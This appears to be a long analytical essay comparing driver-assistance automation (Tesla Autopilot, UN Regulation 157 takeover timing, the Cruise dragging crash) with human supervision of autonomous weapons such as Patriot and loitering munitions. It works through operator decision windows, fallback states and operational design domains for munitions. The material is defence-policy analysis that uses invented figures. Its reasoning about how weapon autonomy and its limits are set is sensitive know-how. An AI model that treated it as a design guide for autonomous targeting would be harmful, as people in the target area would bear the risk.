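California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) adds that Tesla had ended Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January, which also steered customers towards the paid system. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla is suing to overturn the ruling, and EVMagz reports its argument that the regulators never proved consumers had been misled.

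Showing that a name is misleading is much easier than showing that it misled a particular driver. In October 2026 a federal appeals court decertified a class action by buyers of Full Self-Driving because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court did not settle whether the statement was false.

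Two fatal crashes show how the faults overlap. One driver hit a fire engine at 70 miles per hour about 12 minutes after switching on Autopilot. The lawsuit described in *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Crash Into Fire Truck* alleged that he believed the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored the manual, repeated warnings and a row of flashing lights. The parties settled on undisclosed terms.

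A driver in Florida was reaching for his phone in 2019 when his Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour, hit a parked car and killed a 22-year-old woman. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, and the award against the company was about $243 million (快科技, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), while the victims' side says he had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both could be right, since people are more likely to look away from a machine they overrate.

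### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar and computers detect and classify objects in the sky, and its crew launches interceptor missiles at those that seem to be threats. The crew works from a control station where, according to MIT Technology Review, icons on a screen show the computers' classifications. Patriot also sends aircraft a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer.

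At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Americans had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path as it began its descent matched the profile for such missiles in Patriot's computer, and its identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not respond.

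The soldiers' screen therefore showed an icon for a type of missile built to destroy radars like theirs, and nothing that contradicted it. They had a few minutes at most to decide before a missile could reach them.

The British inquiry blamed more than the crew. The ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) gives the misidentification as the immediate cause and lists the failed IFF and the wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles among the contributory factors. Programmers had based the criteria on missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have used a much tighter profile of what Iraq was known to have. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* gives the full list, which also includes the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training, aircraft routing and the battery's "autonomous" operation.

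The term "autonomous mode" is confusing here. According to FlightGlobal, the battery was in this mode because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. "Autonomous" meant that the battery was working without its normal links to other units, and its soldiers still fired the missile.

US Central Command took a narrower view of the cause. In a statement reported by Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, it blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is consistent with the British findings, because British investigators thought the rules were part of the problem. Like the Patriot crew, the Tesla drivers who had their hands on the wheel had done what the system checked for.

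In April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records the case as a misclassification, after which a human approved firing. A third shootdown nearly occurred when a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

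The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's advisory panel, reviewed all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, the board's January 2005 report found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The board still judged Patriot a substantial success because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all cases in which a crew would have been right to trust the computer.

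These inquiries predate J3016 by about a decade, so any comparison with Level 2 is a later inference. The cases fit the first fault best, since the crews trusted the computer's label too much. The crew that shot down the Tornado paid attention to the screen and acted on what it showed, and nothing in the findings suggests that they were drowsy, distracted or confused about their system's mode.

The Patriot crew was also worse placed than a driver to notice the error. In most of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA could time, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for several seconds. A Patriot crew has no such direct view. What it knew about the Tornado came mainly from the system that had misclassified it, and it lacked the links that might have provided an independent check. More vigilance would not have helped much unless it had led somebody to doubt the classification and find another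 way to check it.

### Whether "human on the loop" misleads

The name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the machine could do, while "human on the loop" is more likely to exaggerate what the person can do. The phrase implies that somebody is watching and can intervene, but it doesn't specify what that person can see or whether there is time to act on it.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, draws this distinction in defining the term. The operator of a supervised weapon can intervene "in principle", but in practice some time will pass between the failure and the correction, and the weapon can go on firing during that time. A slow data link may cause the delay, or the operator may need time to notice the problem and work out what to do.

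According to Scharre, operators have effective control over an autonomous system only if they can predict how it will behave where they are using it, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it does. A stop button provides only part of the ability to correct it. A crew that doesn't know how broad the target profile is can't predict the weapon's behavior, and so will have no reason to press the button.

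Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that guns like Phalanx will destroy a friendly target that matches their criteria. A minister who hears that such a gun has a human on the loop might reasonably but wrongly conclude that this can't happen.

The two terms probably mislead different people, though. Tesla used the name "Autopilot" to sell cars to the people who would supervise the system. Weapon crews learn their job from drills and manuals, so a loose phrase in a policy document is unlikely to change how they watch a screen. It could mislead the officials who approve the weapon and the public who are told it is under control. They might then accept less time for the crew to react, or a poorer display, than they would if they had a full description of the arrangement. This concern rests only on reasoning about the words, while a survey also supports the case against "Autopilot".

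Even a human "in the loop" would have offered little protection in 2003, when people fired on the Tornado and approved the shot at the F/A-18. Requiring human approval, which Scharre regards as a natural fail-safe, does give the operator a chance to stop each attack, but operators whose only information comes from the machine will usually accept its output.

A better description of a supervised weapon would state what the operator sees besides the machine's conclusion, how many seconds the operator normally has to decide, and how many shots the weapon could fire in that time. Changing only the name achieves less. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name of its system, which makes the driver's role clearer but can't keep drivers alert.

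### What training can fix

The obvious objection is that soldiers differ from ordinary drivers. Anyone with a driving licence can use a Level 2 feature as soon as they buy the car, but weapon crews have to qualify first, and they work under orders, usually alongside other people. If drivers fail mainly because nobody taught them what the system does, trained crews should do far better.

Training should help with the first two faults. The Insurance Institute also studied how well people understood the driver-assistance display in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz. FenderBender reports that almost all participants could tell when the cruise control had changed speed or detected a car ahead, but many missed other key information. An instructor could explain the symbols that convey it. A Patriot crew could also learn which flight paths the computer is likely to mistake for a missile's.

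The Patriot crews' training had not done this. FlightGlobal describes the soldiers who shot down the Tornado as newly trained. Experience might not have been enough either, judging by an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). According to the briefing, control officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". No friendly aircraft descends like a ballistic missile, so a crew can safely get into the habit of trusting the computer to identify ballistic missiles, but that habit is dangerous when the computer has to tell a missile from a descending jet.

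The Army could answer that this calls for better training, and it largely does. Exercises could include friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled hostile, and instructors could credit crews that hold fire. Crews would then at least have practised rejecting a label, which they seldom need to do when the computer is working well.

But even very thorough training does not eliminate the problem. Navy fighter pilots are among the most carefully trained operators, yet Cummings recalls that during her three years flying the F-18, an early computer-controlled fighter, an average of one person a month died. She attributes all of those deaths to problems between human and machine, and describes pilots who were unsure whether they or the computer were in control. This is one pilot's recollection in an interview, not an accident study, but a lack of training seems unlikely to explain the mode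 confusion she describes.

Her work since then has concentrated on design. She models how much information reaches operators, how much they can handle and what the task demands, and argues that cars that depend on a driver to intervene need a way to detect whether the driver is paying attention. For a weapon crew, the equivalents would include shorter watches and a display that shows why the computer has classified something as a missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado also needed a working link to someone who knew that two British jets were on their way home.

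## Takeover requests and the safe state to fall back to

A Level 3 car that detects something it can't handle warns the driver, keeps driving while it waits, and stops by itself if nobody responds.

Weapon designers could copy the detection and the warning fairly easily, since a munition can send its operator an alert and a radar can sound an alarm. Waiting and stopping are harder to copy, because a weapon may have only seconds to wait and may have no equivalent of stopping at the roadside.

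### The ten-second rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the timing for automated lane keeping, in effect a Level 3 feature. Drivers may use it only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited the speed to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. The handover runs as follows:

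1. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. If the event is a surprise, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.
2. Within 4 seconds the car must escalate the warning and add one that the driver can feel.
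3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to stop itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure it may begin at once.

The car then switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, and can't move off again until the driver acts.

At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and needs about another 160 to stop at that rate of braking. A car that holds its speed therefore has to start warning the driver more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. It may detect a fallen load much later than that, so the regulation can give the driver ten seconds only because it also requires the system to keep driving during the wait, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

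The car also has to check that the driver is available to respond. It looks for at least two signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't find them, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later. Any film playing on the car's screen stops when the request begins.

### What counts as taking over

Researchers disagree about when a driver has taken over. Some measure takeover time up to the moment the hands return to the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, instead measures it up to the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The time to get hands on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps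 because the movement is mostly reflex, while the time to the first deliberate input varies much more. In one experiment, undistracted young drivers took 2.58 seconds on average to make that input in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

The review cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages of the separate studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers take over quickly but a few take much longer, so a designer who allows only the average time will give many of the slower drivers too little time.

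Even deliberate steering doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, tested this with 30 Volvo employees on public roads in Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with a hidden wheel and pedals. After a takeover request, participants had six seconds to take control by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel.

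One second after the request, only 8 per cent of drivers' gaze was on the road ahead, because they were looking at the message on the instrument panel. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal. A driver could therefore be in control for nine seconds, or 200 metres at 80 km/h, while paying less attention than usual. Practice over four requests made no significant difference. A better-placed message might shorten the delay, but looking at the road is necessary, not sufficient, for understanding what is happening on it.

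The UN regulation partly addresses this problem. Taking hold of the wheel during a takeover request doesn't switch the system off unless the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can still override the system by steering or braking firmly enough. The attentiveness check shows where the driver is looking, and a camera can't show much more than that.

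Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, although Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. The studies they tabulate recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. They find that drivers responded with an average of six seconds to spare, more than twice the takeover time. A driver given much longer may see nothing wrong and dismiss the request as a false alarm.

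*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving the lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites other researchers who concluded that drivers in some situations have almost no chance of regaining stable control, and who recommended that the car stop without asking them to take over.

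### The operator's window

A weapon operator's time can be worked out in a similar way:

*operator's window = distance ÷ speed − link delay − last useful moment*

The link delay is the time for the picture to reach the operator plus the time for the command to get back. The last useful moment is the time before impact at which a command stops making any difference. The figures in both examples are invented.

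| | Munition approaching its target | Missile approaching a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,200 m | 6,000 m |
| Speed | 60 m/s | 300 m/s |
| Time to impact | 20 s | 20 s |
| Link delay | 1 s | 1 s |
| Last useful moment | 3 s before impact, when the munition can no longer turn away | 12 s before impact, when an interceptor must fire |
| Operator's window | **16 s** | **7 s** |

Both weapons are 20 seconds from impact, although the missile is five times as fast. The operator has less time to decide in the missile's case only because the last useful moment to act comes earlier. An operator can call off a munition until shortly before it hits, but an interceptor needs time to reach the missile.

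The formula also gives the distance at which the window closes. The operator has no time left once the munition is within 240 metres of the target, and the ship's crew has none once the missile is within 3.9 kilometres. To give the crew 15 seconds, about as long as the Gothenburg drivers needed to start watching the road normally, the radar would have to raise the alarm when the missile was 8.4 kilometres away. If the missile flew at 600 metres per second and nothing else in the original example changed, the window would be minus three seconds, so somebody would have to decide before the missile appeared whether the ship's defences could fire by themselves.

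The road figures can't be compared directly with these windows. A crew on watch is already at its screens, while a Level 3 driver may be reading a magazine, so the crew should start responding sooner. But the crew's decision may be much harder, as it was for the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. An armed force would need to time its own crews in exercises that include such cases, then compare the slower crews' times with the window.

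The window also applies only when the operator has a single decision to make. If four munitions need decisions at the same moment, an operator with 16 seconds has four seconds for each.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, makes the broader claim that weapons move too fast for people to exercise meaningful oversight, and argues that people should therefore certify them through rigorous testing before use. Her claim is right for the faster missile but too sweeping for a slow munition with a good link, whose operator might have time to notice something that testing couldn't have revealed, such as a bus next to the target.

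### What a weapon could fall back to

A car can nearly always reach its minimal risk condition and stay there without further action. No single action puts every weapon in an equivalent state. The entries below are inferences from how the weapons work.

| Response | Loitering munition | Mine | Defensive gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Breaks off its attack, but stays armed and airborne | Possible only if someone can switch it off remotely | Stops firing and leaves the crew exposed |
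| Return | Needs fuel, navigation and a way to land; brings a live warhead back to its crew | Someone has to go and lift it | Does not apply |
| Self-destruction | Scatters fragments over whatever is below | Removes the mine, but may injure anyone nearby | Destroys the crew's protection |
| Self-deactivation | Falls to the ground as an unexploded warhead | Can no longer go off by itself, but the explosive remains | Has the same effect as an abort until someone restores it |

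A munition that breaks off its attack still needs a safe way to end its flight before its fuel runs out. Self-destruction over open ground may be the closest equivalent to a car stopping on the hard shoulder, but self-destruction over a town could kill people whom the original attack did not endanger. A planner could reduce this risk by choosing an empty disposal area before launch and keeping the munition within reach of it. The munition has no fallback in the last three seconds of the invented attack, when it is less than 180 metres from its target.

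The idea of a safe state to fall back to fits the defensive gun worst. A crew that suspects its radar has mislabelled a friendly aircraft as a missile can stop firing, but if the object is a missile, it will hit the ship. Suppose that holding fire against a real missile would kill 20 people on average, and that shooting down a friendly jet would kill two. If deaths are all that count, firing is the better choice whenever the chance of a missile is above about 9 per cent. A crew that followed this rule would sometimes fire at objects that were almost ten times as likely to be friendly as hostile.

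Few people, and certainly not the aircrew, would call that a safe state. Stopping a car usually reduces the danger to its passengers and most other road users, but when a gun stops firing, the people it might have hit are safer and the people it protects are in more danger. Someone therefore has to decide whose risk to minimise.

A restricted mode might serve better than a complete stop. A gun with a doubtful radar picture could fire only at objects flying faster than any friendly aircraft in the area, or only into a sector that friendly pilots have orders to avoid. This would give up some of the crew's protection to make the pilots somewhat safer. Somebody would still have to set the speed and the sector correctly beforehand.

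### Rules for mines since 1907

For more than a century, governments have required some weapons to make themselves harmless. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so after they miss.

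These rules amount to rough limits on time, place and target, and none requires the weapon to understand its surroundings. A clock can disarm a drifting mine, and a switch held closed by cable tension can disarm a moored mine when the cable breaks.

The convention had less direct effect than its clear wording suggests. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it doesn't cover modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. But the study concludes that the convention shaped customary law on sea mines.

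Land mines are subject to a stricter rule. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1996 and has 106 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, explains that mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have both a self-destruction mechanism, which blows the mine up, and a self-deactivation mechanism, which makes it inoperable by using up an essential part, such as a battery.

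Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 100 out of 1,000 mines, the most allowed, survive past day 30, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them by day 120.

The drafters accepted that the fallback would sometimes fail, and specified how often. A buyer of loitering munitions could ask for the same kind of figure. If 500 munitions found no target and 10 per cent failed to self-destruct, 50 unexploded warheads would remain on the ground. The buyer could then insist on a better self-destruct mechanism, or at least plan to clear the warheads.

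However, a timer does not respond to anything that happens before it runs out. If villagers come home on the second day, the mine remains dangerous to them for up to four more weeks, even if it works as designed. The protocol's alternative is to control the place: UNODA notes that the protocol allows mines without these mechanisms inside areas that are fenced, marked and monitored.

### The Cruise crash

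On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was controlled by General Motors. The taxi had no driver to take over, so it had to select and carry out its own fallback.

The taxi's sensors detected the first collision, and the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting the woman, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, which summarises a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. It then stopped, and if it had stayed there, it would already have been in something like a minimal risk condition.

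Fortune (2024) reports that the software instead classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. The vehicle dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries and, according to Cummings, spent almost a year in hospital.

The software chose to pull over, which makes sense after a minor side impact because it gets a damaged car out of traffic, but that wasn't the kind of accident that had happened. Fox Business reports that, according to Exponent, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Reuters adds that the car did not classify or track the woman or her legs, and that Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and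 would have investigated before driving on.

Accounts conflict about the seconds before the crash. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, while Cummings writes that it predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up. This disagreement matters for judging the first impact but not the pullover, because in both accounts the car moved off without registering the woman beneath it.

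Cruise's early communications with some regulators described the car as stopping after the impact and left out the dragging, according to documents that Fortune cites. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly for failing to disclose the dragging, the company acknowledged in a statement carried by TipRanks. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors for a review that Cruise commissioned. Cruise's summary of the review says that staff played, or tried to play, the full video for officials but did not point out the dragging aloud, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Smith (2024), in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, cautions that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors.

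The crash shows a weakness in any fallback that depends on a diagnosis. A machine usually needs its fallback when something has gone wrong, and the same fault may have made its information about the situation unreliable. Cruise's taxi had to identify what it had hit and where it was before it could determine whether to move. A munition that flies to a disposal area also needs accurate position data. If its navigation is wrong, it may destroy itself over a village.

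One remedy is to make the first response as simple as possible. After any collision, a car could stay still until a person had checked around and under it. This would block traffic more often, and staying still could be fatal in a tunnel fire or on a level crossing. For a munition, the simple response might be to disarm the warhead first and deal with the flight afterwards. A disarmed munition can still injure someone, but it is likely to do much less damage than an armed one if it falls in the wrong place.

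Regulators have since moved towards more cautious language about safe states. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A draft amendment from May, listed by the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", which seems right after the Cruise crash. SAE International, commenting on an earlier draft, noted that makers would not have to report a fallback failure if the car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with others on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A weapon programme with the same rule would record a munition that self-destructed over a crowded market as a successful fallback.

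### When the link fails

A Level 3 driver sits in the car, so a takeover request travels only about a metre. A munition's operator may be many kilometres away, and an enemy may be jamming the radio. A lost link counts as an infinite delay in the formula, so the window is zero however slowly the munition flies.

Under jamming, a weapon may receive no answer from its operator, however attentive the operator is. A weapon that needs approval for each attack then doesn't attack, while one that attacks unless someone stops it goes ahead. In the second case, a human *on* the loop is effectively *out* of it, although nobody decided to give up supervision.

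The timing of the link loss also matters. A Ukrainian drone that loses its link on the last stretch is carrying out a decision its pilot has already made, although the pilot can no longer change that decision if a civilian walks into view. If the link fails while a munition is still searching, no human has chosen a target, so continuing would mean the munition selects one itself.

Both defaults have drawbacks. If munitions abort whenever they lose contact, the enemy can protect any target by putting a jammer next to it. Commanders will then press for a default that continues the attack, which will let jamming remove the human veto. US policy requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to end the engagement or get input from its operator, but with the link down it can only end the engagement.

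A jammer may also disrupt satellite navigation, which makes both the return flight and the disposal area unreliable. Designers therefore need at least one fallback that works without a radio or a map, such as a timer that disarms the warhead. The hour in the Hague convention would be far too long for such a timer. In an hour, a mine drifts an assumed three kilometres, whereas a Harpy at top speed could fly 185. An aircraft's time limit after losing contact would have to be based on how far its commander is willing to let it fly unsupervised. At 60 metres per second, a limit of two kilometres allows about 33 seconds.

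## What an operational design domain for a weapon would contain

An ODD for a weapon would set out in one specification the many conditions that somebody has to settle before launch, including how far a munition may fly after it loses contact, how long it may search, what it may search for, and who must not be nearby. A car has no targets, so engineers would have to keep the form of an ODD and change much of its content.

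### Conditions that must all hold

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that SAE International's definition of an ODD never explains what an "operating condition" is, and builds a new definition from attributes such as road type, speed and whether pedestrians are present. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of values these attributes could take, which covers everything the vehicle might meet. A specification is a list of statements about the attributes. Shakeri's example specifies a motorway, no pedestrians and a speed below 60 km/h. The ODD is the part of the operational domain where every statement is true, and a car monitors it by checking the actual conditions against each statement.

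This scheme can also be applied to weapons, but a weapon needs different attributes and two limits for each. The design limit covers the conditions that engineers built and tested the weapon for. The authorised limit is narrower, and a commander sets it for one use. The table gives both limits for a hypothetical munition that searches for lorry-mounted missile launchers.

| Dimension | Design limits | Authorised limits for one mission | Who or what can check |
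|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two hours, day or night | 30 minutes, in daylight | A clock on board |
| Area and altitude | Within 40 km of the operator, up to 1,500 m above the ground | A marked 10 sq km, 300 to 800 m up | Satellite navigation and an altimeter |
| Target profile | Tanks and missile launchers, by shape and heat | Missile launchers only | Camera and heat sensor |
| Objects and people that must be absent | Crane lorries, which resemble launchers | Anyone on foot within 150 m of the target | The camera in part, otherwise people watching the area |
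| Weather and terrain | Rain but not snow; no dense forest | Dry weather, open farmland | Forecasts and maps before launch, a few sensors afterwards |
| Electronic conditions | Working satellite navigation | Working navigation and radio link | Receivers on board |
| Number of engagements | One | One | The single warhead |

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. An inexpensive clock can check a time limit in any weather, but no instrument can confirm the absence of civilians as easily. A camera may show an empty farmyard while a family is indoors, so the commander has to rely on people who have watched the place and assume that nothing has changed since they looked.

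Crane lorries are on the list because the munition may mistake them for launchers, so it can't be trusted to notice when one is present. Somebody or something else has to check any condition that exists because of a weakness in the sensor. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a German railway specification in which one purpose of an ODD is to work out what sensing a system needs to detect that it has left its limits. Designers who did this for a munition would find some limits that it could never detect by itself.

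The last row has no counterpart in a car's ODD. It is trivial for a munition with one warhead, but an automatic gun can repeat a mistake until it runs out of ammunition. Requiring somebody to reset the gun after three engagements would limit the damage from an unforeseen fault. It would also leave the crew exposed to a fourth missile, so the limit has to depend on how many missiles they expect.

Most of the other rows have support in the literature on weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a Swedish think tank, proposes limits on targets, time and space, and on the presence of civilians. It also suggests excluding some machine-learning designs and requiring a supervisor who can intervene. In J3016's terms, supervision belongs with the level of automation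 rather than the ODD.

Boundaries also need margins for measurement error. Shakeri leaves open how to deal with this error, which matters more when the boundary separates a permitted attack from a forbidden one. Suppose the authorised 10 square kilometres form a square and the munition's position estimate may be off by up to 200 metres. To be sure of striking only inside the square, the munition has to avoid a 200-metre strip along every edge. That leaves 7.6 square kilometres, so about a quarter of the area is unusable.

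An autonomous system won't always stay within its domain, even if the domain is carefully specified. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, regard occasional departures as inevitable, as the surroundings or the system's own components change. They propose a second, reduced domain in which a degraded system may continue to operate under restrictions. If the invented munition's heat sensor failed, the munition might still search and send back pictures but no longer attack.

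### Design limits, authorised limits and the law

Design limits stay the same until engineers modify the weapon or test it in new conditions, while authorised limits may change with every mission. Osborne and Hawkins draw a similar distinction for robots in general. In their account, the customer decides when and for how long the robot may work and which zones it must avoid. They don't count these restrictions as safety requirements, though some may also make the robot safer. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons likewise covers both their design and use.

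A commander can narrow a weapon's design limits but cannot widen them. Ordering a munition to search for four hours, for example, does not supply the fuel or the test results needed for a search that long. A commander can still exceed the limits by accident, for instance by sending the munition over a building site without knowing that it misidentifies crane lorries.

The law sets a third boundary, which nobody can list in full beforehand. According to SIPRI (2023), it is well established that the law of armed conflict limits reliance on autonomous weapons, but people still dispute where those limits lie. On a common reading, the law rules out a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. It is less clear what "specific" means when a program selects the target.

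The legal boundary changes over time. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that an object is a lawful target only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, and that a loitering munition may strike hours or days after activation. A lorry that carried missiles in the morning may be carrying furniture by the afternoon, so attacking it may have become unlawful even though the munition's fuel, sensors and orders have not changed.

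A weapon may therefore attack only where all three sets of limits overlap:

*permitted attacks = design limits ∩ authorised limits ∩ what the law permits*

Here ∩ means "and also within". The invented munition could meet any of these situations during its mission.

| What the munition meets | Within design limits? | Within authorised limits? | Lawful? | May it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher in a field after 20 minutes, with nobody near | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
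| The same launcher after 40 minutes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A launcher after 20 minutes, with a crane lorry close by | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A launcher after 20 minutes, parked against a full hospital | Yes | Yes, because the patients are indoors and the order bars only people on foot | Almost certainly not | No |

The hospital is the most troubling case, because the munition would attack. It can measure, at least roughly, whether it is within its design and authorised limits, but it can't sense whether an attack is lawful. Planners have to translate the law into conditions it can check, such as a ban on attacks within 500 metres of any hospital on the map. Those conditions will miss whatever the planners didn't think of, such as a field hospital that opened yesterday and isn't on the map. Planners can compensate by setting the authorised limits well inside what they believe the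 law allows, and by keeping the mission short enough for their information to stay current.

### Geofences, target profiles and rules of engagement

Military planners already use several kinds of limit, and it would be easy to mistake any of them for an ODD.

A geofence limits only the area, which is one of the seven dimensions of the operational design domain. A munition that stays inside its geofence may still be flying in snow, or an hour after its authorisation ended.

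A target profile covers only the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target. According to SIPRI, the weapon applies force when its sensor data match the profile, so the profile determines what the weapon will attack wherever it is. The profile also has a design version and an authorised version. Schraagen mentions that operators of guns like Phalanx set minimum and maximum values for properties such as an incoming object's speed and angle of approach, within the range the designers allowed.

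Rules of engagement are orders to people about when they may use force. They often depend on things that no sensor measures, such as whether an approaching pilot means harm or whether a senior officer has given permission. Some rules can be converted into authorised limits. For example, "no attacks after dark" becomes a clock setting. "Fire only on a hostile act" is much harder to convert because a person has to interpret the act. The Tornado shootdown involved faults in both the rules of engagement and the target criteria, and correcting one would not have corrected the other.

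### How farm engineers changed the notion

The ODD concept must apply beyond road vehicles to be useful for weapons. Farm machinery is a test case because a tractor, like a weapon, moves in order to do another task.

In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) adapt the carmakers' ODD format for machines that till and harvest. Two of the four authors work for a subsidiary of the farm-machinery maker Claas. Felske and colleagues note that the committee behind the farm-machinery safety standard, ISO 18497, chose not to adopt the J3016 levels. They still thought the ODD worth adapting, which suggests that it transfers to other machines better than the levels do.

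The main addition for farm machinery is a category called "process", which is needed because farm work changes the field, whereas driving leaves a road much as it was. A cultivator turns a stubble field into a cultivated one, and a crop 70 centimetres high is reduced to 20 centimetres. The specification therefore records a starting state, a trigger and an end state, so that engineers can tell which conditions the machine's own work will create.

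A weapon changes its surroundings more abruptly than a car does. The first strike may raise smoke that blocks the camera's view, and it may bring people running to help the wounded, so conditions that held for the first attack can fail for the second. An ODD for a weapon that can attack more than once would need this category too, and perhaps a rule that the weapon must wait for a fresh check of the area after each strike.

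Felske and colleagues also had to decide how to treat anything a specification doesn't mention. Under Shakeri's simplest rule, a car may use every type of road if the specification doesn't mention road types. Felske and colleagues instead exclude anything unlisted, but they include every variety of a listed thing unless the entry is narrowed, so "tractors" covers all tractors and "green tractors" only green ones. Excluding unlisted things is the right default for a weapon, since otherwise an oversight could authorise an attack. But including every variety of a listed thing is dangerous, because a target list that included "armoured vehicles" would also cover armoured ambulances.

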